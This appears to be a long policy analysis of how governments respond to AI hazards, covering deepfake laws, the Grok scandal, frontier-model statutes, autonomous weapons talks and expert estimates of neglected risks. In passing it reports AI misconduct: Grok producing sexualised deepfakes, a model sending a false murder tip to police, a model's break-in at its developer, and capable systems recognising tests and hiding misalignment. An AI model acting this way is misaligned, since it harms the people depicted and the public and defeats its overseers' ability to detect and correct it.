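The four earliest measures in the table all built on existing law or an existing regulator. California already licensed cars and drivers. Virginia banned the sharing of intimate images without consent in 2014 and extended the ban to fakes five years later. European restrictions on automated decisions are older than modern AI. France introduced some in 1978. The law reached a hazard that victims can hardly see because legislators were worried about computers and personal data in general, and didn't need anyone to discover a biased model first.

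Governments can also respond very quickly when they can apply an old law. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that the word "artificial" in the 1991 law covered cloned voices. The calls were an attempt to influence an election, but the ruling also applies to fraudsters.

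*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in federal documents, including bills that never passed. Risks that fit an established category, such as privacy, tend to get more attention and more practical detail, which supports the explanation based on older laws. The gaps tend to be where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible, which supports the legibility explanation.

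The two explanations also overlap in the ratings. A government that already has a suitable law can respond sooner, which improves the warning-time score, so part of the apparent effect of legibility is due to existing law.

### Sexual deepfakes: one federal law and one scandal

The bill that Cruz introduced in June 2024 became the Take It Down Act. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, it was the first federal statute aimed specifically at AI-generated content. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes, without their consent. This ban took effect when the president signed the act on 19 May 2025. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

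It is also the only federal law in Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, which tracked laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private developers and users of AI. The report also includes 27 state laws. Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* counts much more broadly and lists about 100 measures in some 38 states in 2025 alone, out of more than 1,000 bills.

Legibility helps explain why Congress chose this subject, since there were named victims, a clear wrong and an identifiable culprit. But the law also cost industry little. Large platforms including Meta and Google supported it, and most already had systems for removing images. Every explanation except national security predicts that a law like this would pass easily, so its easy passage is weak evidence for any one of them.

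The Grok scandal is a better test of speed, because many governments faced the same event at once. By 31 December 2025, news organisations were reporting that people were using xAI's chatbot to undress women in photographs. The table counts days from that date, using dates from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) and The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

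| Authority | Action | Day |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Formal notice demanding a report within 72 hours | 2 or 3 |
| Paris prosecutors | Confirmed an investigation | 2 |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Demanded an explanation | 5 |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | 8 |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | 10 |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | 11 |
| Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation | 12 |
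| California | Opened an investigation | 14 |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Widened an existing investigation | 15 |
| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation | 26 |

The two sources give dates for India that differ by a day. Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the chatbot.

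These responses were very quick, but they would look slower if the count began with earlier reports of the problem. The news site 404 Media had described Grok removing women's clothes in May 2025, about 240 days before the first official action in the table. Specialists had also warned the White House that Grok's protections were below the industry's norms, according to Lawfare. The hazard was therefore foreseeable and had been reported, but governments acted only once the number of images rose sharply and Grok was posting them in public under its own name.

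Older laws shaped what each government did next. India's notice relied on an act from 2000 and Malaysia's on one from 1998. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X’s Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, attribute much of the difference between countries to their legal frameworks. When Ofcom (2026) announced its next steps in February, it explained that Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, such as X, but does not always cover a chatbot that someone uses alone.

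### Accidents: reports first, other duties later

High legibility evidently doesn't guarantee quick national action. Driverless cars are the most legible hazard, but the federal order that makes companies report crashes came in June 2021, more than three years after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The House had approved a driverless-car bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it, and the road-safety regulator issued the order under powers it already had. A regulator that grants licences can act before anyone dies. California's rule, which gave companies ten days to report a collision, was in force before a self-driving car had killed anyone.

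Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, came sooner after the first prominent case of harm. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. New York's law took effect about a year later. It requires companies to have a way of detecting users' suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person.

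California's version, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. At least every three hours, a company must remind users it knows to be children that the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break. Families can sue if a violation harms them. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will be the first official count of its kind, but it won't measure harm, because a higher number could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting it.

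Legislators acted before there was proof that chatbots cause suicides or an agreed way to count the harm. They had a grieving parent, an identifiable company and a remedy that cost companies little.

### Why did frontier laws come before a catastrophe?

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers harms that nobody has yet suffered. It applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model could contribute to such an incident by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,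 or by evading its developer's or user's control.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first American state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

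The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

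This counts against the idea that governments need victims before they act. But the duties in these laws are legible, even though the danger isn't. The few frontier developers are well known, and a regulator can easily check whether one has published a plan or missed a deadline. Nobody could give legislators a number for the risk of a takeover, so they used computing power and revenue instead.

Cost probably explains even more. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered many of the same dangers. It would have required developers to hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 a year later. He had objected partly because SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models,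 but SB 53 is largely limited to those models too. The big difference is that SB 53 mainly requires publication and reporting.

The danger had also become somewhat more legible in the meantime. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. So the two bills weren't considered under the same conditions, although SB 1047 seems unlikely to have passed in its original form even in 2025.

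Lobbying didn't stop New York's RAISE Act, but it seems to have made it much weaker. The version the legislature passed had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois is some evidence against a purely cost-based explanation, because it requires an annual audit by outsiders, which is a more serious demand than a published plan.

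National security helps to explain which risks these laws name, since both California's law and the European code cover weapons and cyberattacks. It poorly explains who acted, because American states aren't responsible for national defense, yet they acted before Congress. The clearest security measure was the federal government's restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The government didn't need a victim's complaint to act, and the rules were expensive for American chip companies.

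### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

Visibility alone is probably not enough to make governments agree on rules quickly. Autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human control, have been on the United Nations' agenda since 2013, and campaigners, the Pope and the UN secretary-general have all called for limits. Governments did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they undertook only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding.

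About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major weapons producers, opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). We would expect this division if governments were acting on national-security interests. Those interests also explain why some governments that worry about terrorists using AI to make weapons are reluctant to restrict their own weapons.

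The procedure made agreement even harder. The talks took place under a convention with 128 member countries that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The outcome depended on the few countries that were almost certain to object.

The victims of landmines were highly visible, and in October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines outside such a forum. They signed a treaty 14 months later, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Legibility may therefore lead to a treaty without persuading the countries whose weapons matter most.

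Autonomous weapons may also be less legible than they look. The result of a drone strike is easy to see, but the wreckage won't necessarily show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Activists say that drones have already attacked on their own in a few conflicts, though not widely.

### Structural risks and the data-centre votes

Very few laws address structural risks directly. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or other automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported almost a year later that none of about 160 companies had ticked it. Congress has not passed a similar measure, and one proposal that American Action Forum describes would make reporting on AI and jobs voluntary.

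The EU's Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, restricts how the largest online platforms can use their dominance, but legislators didn't write it for AI. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is relevant to gradual disempowerment. But the requirement applies to each system separately, so it could miss a ministry that slowly loses the ability to work without these systems.

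Data centres are the big exception to this inaction. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. The restrictions passed almost everywhere, and the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the centres worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

No single company controls the spread of AI infrastructure, but each data centre has an address and an owner. Residents can compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, and they usually hear of a planning application before construction starts. A single data centre would therefore score fairly well on all four criteria, even though the competition that produced it scores only 5. This is good evidence that legibility matters, and that it depends on how large a part of a problem people consider.

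Blocking a data centre can cost a company a great deal, so these local decisions are also good evidence that expensive measures can pass. Lobbying may work less well when voters decide directly. Existing law also helped, because local governments already decide what people may build and where.

The votes can have only a limited effect on AI. A company that loses in one town can apply in the next or build abroad, and a developer with fewer data centres may be under more pressure to hurry. Residents might fully protect their water supply without making the competition between AI companies any safer.

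### How long does a law take?

Hung and colleagues report that some federal measures took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. That figure is useful for comparison, but the measure behind it had little to do with AI safety. It was a section of a flood-forecasting act that set up a research fellowship and listed AI as a possible topic. Another measure, on AI training for government purchasing staff, took 445 days.

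These measures suggest that a federal law can easily take a year or two even when almost nobody objects. Those times aren't an upper limit, because the figures include only measures that passed.

| Law | From first proposal to enactment | From first proposal to full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | 335 days | 700 days |
| California's SB 53 | 265 days | 359 days |
| SB 53, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 | 600 days | 694 days |

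The measured delay in regulating AI depends heavily on the starting point. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) puts the delay behind the EU's AI Act at about 610 days, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the act's entry into force in August 2024. But the European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, before most people had heard of generative AI, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out. Counted from the proposal, the act took 1,198 days to enter into force, and it was due to apply generally two years after that.

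The same paper simulates two ways of catching up. If legislators finish a year earlier, the total burden on society falls by 64.2%. If they finish at the same time but shorten the rollout from two years to one, it falls by 30.3%. The two approaches work about equally well per year gained, because in the model the shorter rollout brings the midpoint of the response forward by only six months. A government that can't pass a law any faster might therefore still gain a lot by enforcing it sooner.

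These delays matter most for cyberattacks, which surged only about four months after the Five Eyes alert. None of the laws in the table passed that quickly. Regulators who already had the power to act did so within days or weeks, as with Grok and the fake Biden calls. For fast hazards, the powers a government has before the warning probably matter more than how quickly it can legislate afterwards.

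### Does a law reduce the harm?

The Grok scandal shows that governments can act on a risk without ending it. On 14 January 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The next day Ofcom called X's new safeguards "a welcome development". Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. But people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and in June *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

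Britain had passed a law that could have applied to users from the start, but it was not yet in force. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that a 2025 act made it an offence to create intimate images of someone without their consent, or to ask for them. Ministers did not announce that they would bring the offence into force until 12 January, in the middle of the scandal.

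The technology secretary said that Ofcom's investigation "must not take months and months". By 14 October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites Reuters' findings that Grok would produce sexualised images of people even when users told it the people had not consented.

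Part of the delay comes from limits on Ofcom's powers. It can ask a court to restrict access to a service, but in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) concedes that this process doesn't allow "particularly speedy action". Even an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests a new power to make companies act at once in urgent cases. Meanwhile, Ofcom has tried to prevent the next scandal by warning technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place to stop intimate deepfakes from spreading.

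Some laws change little because companies can avoid them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for these audits at 391 employers and found them at only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because an employer can decide that its tool has too little influence on hiring to be covered. A regulator would have to investigate each company to find out, so the law has done little to make a hidden hazard more visible.

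The frontier laws may have a similar weakness. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. But the tip injured nobody and the model hadn't deceived Anthropic, so it probably wasn't a critical safety incident under the law. Reporting deadlines also run from the day a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its models, so neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline could have started before then.

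## Which severe risks get little official attention, and what is likely to be addressed next?

Among the AI risks that experts consider most severe, concentration of power gets the least attention in American federal policy. Experts put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18%, but only one of 684 federal documents on AI sets out concrete measures against it. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks only slightly higher, at 21%, yet 48 documents contain concrete measures against those.

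These numbers come from two studies that use the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Many of the categories are broader than the thirteen hazards, so they match only roughly. For example, sexual deepfakes fall under fraud, and biological weapons share a category with cyberattacks.

### How did the studies measure attention and severity?

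Hung and colleagues took their documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The documents included federal bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents that were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on each risk: 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for clear procedures against the risk, usually at least a paragraph long. A document had to address the risk itself, not just describe how an agency supervises AI.

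Breadth of coverage is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that include concrete measures. Toxic content has the greatest depth, but only 17 of the 38 documents that mention it (45%) include measures. Depth means little when very few documents mention a risk, so it also helps to look at the documents with measures as a share of all 684.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates severity using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

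Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years. The study reports the average of these estimates. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

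The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

### Where do expert concern and official attention differ?

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Documents that mention it | Documents with concrete measures |
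|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 251 (36.7%) | 41 (6.0%) |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 91 (13.3%) | 25 (3.7%) |
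| Environmental harm | – | 12% | 38 (5.6%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | 11% | 36 (5.3%) | 7 (1.0%) |
| Fraud | – | 5–10% | 160 (23.4%) | 62 (9.1%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | – | 5–10% | 16 (2.3%) | 0 |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the 684 documents. A dash marks a figure that the study gives only in a chart. The 17% for AI pursuing its own goals is the figure with mitigations plus the eight points by which mitigations reduced it. The 5–10% ranges follow from the finding that, with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and only five stayed above 10%.

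The experts did not clearly rank weapons and cyberattacks above concentration of power. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power, mostly overlap. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% named concentration of power, again the two highest shares. Yet 48 times as many documents contain measures against weapons and cyberattacks as against concentration of power.

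Other social and economic risks also get little attention. Only two documents have concrete measures against environmental harm, and none has any against the devaluation of human effort. Devaluation of human effort is the closest category to gradual disempowerment, though the match is loose. A separate category for the loss of human agency gets slightly more attention, with 64 mentions and 16 sets of measures.

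A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), used a different method and found much the same. It scored 21 AI governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, so at least 36% of the scores were zero. The instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed.

Low legibility could explain this pattern, since these harms are hard to trace to a culprit. But Hung and colleagues suggest another reason: social and economic risks raise questions about who should get what. Legislators who agree that nobody should build a biological weapon may still disagree about how much wealth an AI company should have, and perfect data would not settle that disagreement.

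### Why do so many documents mention competition and so few address it?

More than a third of the documents (251) mention competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that make them more likely to release unsafe systems. Only 41 of those documents, or 16%, contain concrete measures against such races. Fewer documents (163) mention a lack of transparency in AI systems, but more (72) contain measures against it.

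Some of the 251 documents may not be about the danger. American officials often cite competition with China as a reason to develop AI faster. A document that only makes this argument should score 1, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the classification project, found that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk wherever it uses the language of governance. The model could easily have counted some calls to win the race as warnings about the danger.

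Even a legislator who takes the danger seriously has few good options, because a country's laws can't make a foreign military slow down, though they can require every company that sells AI there to explain how its systems work.

The experts seem surprisingly hopeful about competitive dynamics. Their estimate for this risk drops from 16.6% to 7% with pragmatic mitigations, a larger proportional fall than for any other risk with both figures in the table. However, the scenario assumes that organisations and governments are all making an effort, and getting everyone to do that is most of the problem in a race. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

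### How reliable is the comparison?

Counting documents exaggerates how much governments have done, because a bill that failed counts as much as a law in force. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) refers to 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, so most of the 684 documents are probably something else. The count also gives a major executive order the same weight as a minor research programme.

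However, the archive mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. This matters a great deal for concentration of power, because governments already have competition law, such as the 1890 act that the US Justice Department relied on in its case against Google. The omission also affects the picture for fraud. Experts consider finance extremely vulnerable to it, but only 20% of the federal documents on AI fraud mention the financial sector. That gap may be much less serious than it looks, because banks have had to follow rules against fraud for decades.

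The study also leaves out state and foreign law. This omission matters most for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, because only ten federal documents have measures against that risk, while laws in California and the EU cover loss of control.

It is harder to say how often the model misclassified a document. Before using the model, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents, according to CSET. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way. Its *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, warned that the model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for that category to be reliable. The table therefore omits the category, although the model labelled 267 documents as mentioning it.

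Hung and colleagues also mistakenly swap the definitions of fraud and weapons in their appendix. If the counts are swapped too, 62 documents have measures against weapons and cyberattacks instead of 48, and the contrast with concentration of power is even greater.

Ordinary errors probably wouldn't remove that contrast. Twenty documents mention concentration of power only briefly. If the model missed concrete measures in half of them, 11 documents would contain measures, still only 1.6% of the total. A bigger concern is that the collection ends in January 2026, so it misses everything federal officials proposed after the cyberattacks of that autumn.

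The experts' percentages are beliefs that nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes. They look high, with 18 of the 24 risks given at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they didn't assess the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. But if 85% is far too high, then either the risks are strongly correlated or the experts overestimated them.

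The 18% estimate for concentration of power is high partly because "catastrophe" is defined broadly enough to include a financial loss of $100 billion. That is about a third of 1% of what the American economy produces in a year, and an ordinary recession can cost more. Forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have given estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The 18% could therefore mostly reflect the risk of economic damage or harm to democracy, with very little of it reflecting the risk of mass death.

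The choice of experts probably raised the estimates as well. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records, and those most worried about AI may have been most willing to take part. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the researchers' announcement of the study, Vasco Grilo wondered whether the answers would change much if the question covered all causes and not only AI. If they wouldn't, the experts may have been estimating the overall danger of cyberattacks or inequality rather than what AI adds.

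The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the estimates themselves, since a bias that raises every estimate doesn't change the order. It still isn't completely reliable, because different specialists rated different risks. For example, only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

### Which hazards suffer from structural neglect?

Structural neglect persists even as a hazard grows, because the hazard does not produce the signals that prompt governments to act. Governments neglect many other hazards only until the damage grows. A hazard is structurally neglected if it is severe, few documents contain measures against it, and a regulator would get no clearer signal if it became twice as bad.

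In the expert study, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so the list can't be narrowed by severity. The risks differ much more in how much official attention they get and how likely they are to be addressed next. A risk can reasonably be called neglected if fewer than 2% of the federal documents contain concrete measures to address it.

| Hazard | Documents with measures, closest category | Would a growing hazard give a clearer signal? | Structural neglect? |
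|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 9.1% | Yes, more victims would complain | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | 7.0% | Yes, more companies would report breaches | No |
| Competition that rewards haste | 6.0% | Only through accidents that people blame on one company | Borderline |
| Errors and bias in automated decisions | 5.4% | Seldom, without an audit | No |
| Takeover by misaligned systems | 1.5% | Doubtful, because the systems might hide it | Yes in federal policy, less so elsewhere |
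| Job displacement | 1.0% | Yes, unemployment would rise | No |
| Concentration of power | 0.1% | Yes, but acting on it would become harder | Borderline |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0% | No | Yes, if the danger is real |

The other five hazards do not qualify as severe risks that get little official attention. Driverless-car crashes, sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots leave victims or families who can complain. If current models misbehaved more, they would leave more evidence in developers' logs and on other people's websites. A biological attack might come without warning, but governments already pay attention to biological weapons.

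Governments are neglecting job displacement, and only seven documents have measures against inequality and unemployment. But a low count doesn't show that a risk will stay neglected. Governments will probably address this one eventually, because a sharp rise in unemployment would soon show in the official figures and politicians would have to answer to millions of voters.

Errors in automated decisions, by contrast, get official attention even though the victims can rarely see the pattern. Of the 87 documents that mention unfair discrimination by AI, 37 contain measures against it, one of the highest rates for any risk. Officials could build on anti-discrimination laws that are older than AI.

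The warning signs of an AI takeover could weaken as the danger grows, because more capable systems are better at recognising tests. The laws in California, New York and the EU make official neglect less likely to last, but they don't help with behaviour that a developer hasn't noticed.

Competition produces plenty of signals, but officials can respond to them in the wrong way. If a rival country releases a powerful model, they may conclude that their own developers should move faster, which makes the race worse. Competition does not meet the test for little official attention, because 41 documents contain measures on it. It would come closer to meeting the test if many of those documents turned out to be about winning the race.

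Concentration of power is also hard to classify. Market shares, profits and political donations are fairly visible, so a regulator would notice if a few AI companies became much more powerful. But those companies would also have more money for lobbying, and the government might depend on them for tax revenue and for its own computer systems. The government might therefore become less likely to act as the evidence grew. This resembles structural neglect, although the definition refers to missing signals and here the signals exist.

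Gradual disempowerment fits the theory best, because better services and strong growth could hide people's loss of influence. But we would also expect it to score low for official attention if the theory were wrong. And the data cover a single period, so they can't show whether any hazard has grown while officials continued to neglect it.

### Could visible crises make prevention harder?

Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that neglect of slow risks can reinforce itself. On this account, AI systems that choose what people see will favour shocking events, so governments will spend more time on visible crises. Each crisis takes money and skilled staff from prevention. An economist hired to study long-term risks, for example, eventually leaves after being repeatedly pulled into emergencies. Over time, the government loses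 everyone who could plan for a slow danger, and it hands over more decisions to AI because AI is faster.

The model behind the argument is a short equation for an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ).

C is the capacity, D is the share of decisions left to AI, and U is 1 in a year when the institution doesn't use its capacity and 0 otherwise. In the main scenario, the loss from delegation, δ, is 0.08 and the loss from disuse, α, is 0.09. A ministry that leaves half its decisions to AI but whose staff keep practising loses 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%, of its capacity a year and has 66% left after ten years. If the staff don't practise, it loses 13% a year and has 25% left.

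In the simulations, capacity becomes too low to recover after 15 to 20 years in the main scenario, and after 8 to 50 years with other loss rates. Giving people a formal way to challenge AI decisions delays this by about five to ten years. Protecting the prevention budget so that emergencies can't use it up delays it until about year 38.

These figures come from a simulation in which both terms of Sahoo's equation subtract from capacity, so an institution can never rebuild capacity by hiring or training. The most striking result is that a point of no return appears at every loss rate tested. This follows from the equation, because capacity that can only fall will eventually drop below almost any threshold if delegation continues, although the paper treats it as a robust finding.

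The paper's historical evidence is also weak. It reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. It describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year. The percentages make sense only as shares of combined prevention and emergency spending, which was about $175 billion in both years. The drop also depends on how one sorts programmes into the two groups, and it doesn't show that the government lost expertise.

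Some crises have increased prevention. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs against biological attacks. That money, however, was for the same kind of danger as the crisis. A wave of cyberattacks is likely to improve preparation for cyberattacks, but it could still take staff away from a slower problem such as concentration of power. This narrower version of Sahoo's claim is plausible, and researchers could test it by tracking what regulators' staff work on before and after a crisis.

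### What is likely to come next?

Governments' past actions suggest that they will next adopt measures that are cheap for industry, build on existing law and respond to something people have noticed. Several proposals were pending in December 2026, and they differ greatly on these points.

The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, as they did with the Take It Down Act after it lapsed at the end of 2024. That act took 335 days to become law. At the same pace, a new bill introduced on 3 January would become law in early December 2027.

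Of the structural risks, legislators are most likely to address job losses first. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. They would also have to report positions they decided not to fill because of AI, which existing figures leave out. Reporting costs little and has support from both parties. But employers would decide for themselves whether AI caused a layoff or an unfilled position, and almost none admitted that AI was the reason when New York asked. A state could pass such a law sooner than Congress.

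A federal law on the most capable models is perhaps a little more likely, because some of the industry wants one. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that face different rules in California, New York and Illinois have an obvious reason to want a single law, but safety advocates have reason to oppose one weaker than existing state laws.

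The standard of proof in the leaked bill would work much better for some hazards than for others. A laboratory test might persuade a judge that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evidence of a coming AI takeover would probably be a set of incidents that could each have an innocent explanation, and requiring the threat to be "imminent" might prevent the court from acting until it was too late for a useful response.

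The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a new federal department. Of these American proposals, only this one would directly stop domestic companies from racing each other. It would also cost them more than any AI law so far, and it has no obvious older law to build on.

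In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be less disruptive but hard to enforce, because AI already does part of the research at leading companies and a law would have to define how much it may do. Even METR, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments took 13 years to agree to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but they could still agree quickly on a general, non-binding text on AI risks.

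The following estimates are rough, and a serious incident could change all of them.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Hazards it mainly concerns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at the UN agree on a non-binding AI framework | Several | 45% |
| Congress passes a law on the most capable models | Weapons, cyberattacks, takeover | 25% |
| Congress makes companies report AI-related job losses | Job displacement | 15% |
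| Congress bans AI that builds better AI | Takeover, competition | 4% |
| Congress passes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act or something close to it | Takeover, competition | 1% |
| Governments at the UN adopt a binding AI treaty that includes the US and China | Several | 1% |

None of these measures is mainly about concentration of power or gradual disempowerment. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert study, suggests that problems like these may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models. Concentration of power is more likely to be addressed than gradual disempowerment, because governments could use existing competition law against an AI company.

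Governments will probably not address gradual disempowerment until an event makes it easier to see. Suppose a ministry's AI systems failed for two weeks and no one left could process pensions by hand. Legislators would then have angry pensioners, a department to blame and a fairly cheap remedy, which is to make every ministry practise working without AI.

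## Should work go first to the risks that are hardest to see?

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, published the best-known argument for putting hidden risks first. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* he claims that solving the problems everyone understands can make a catastrophe more likely. The argument works only if AI companies hold back systems with known problems, and so far they have done little of this.

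### How could solving a problem do harm?

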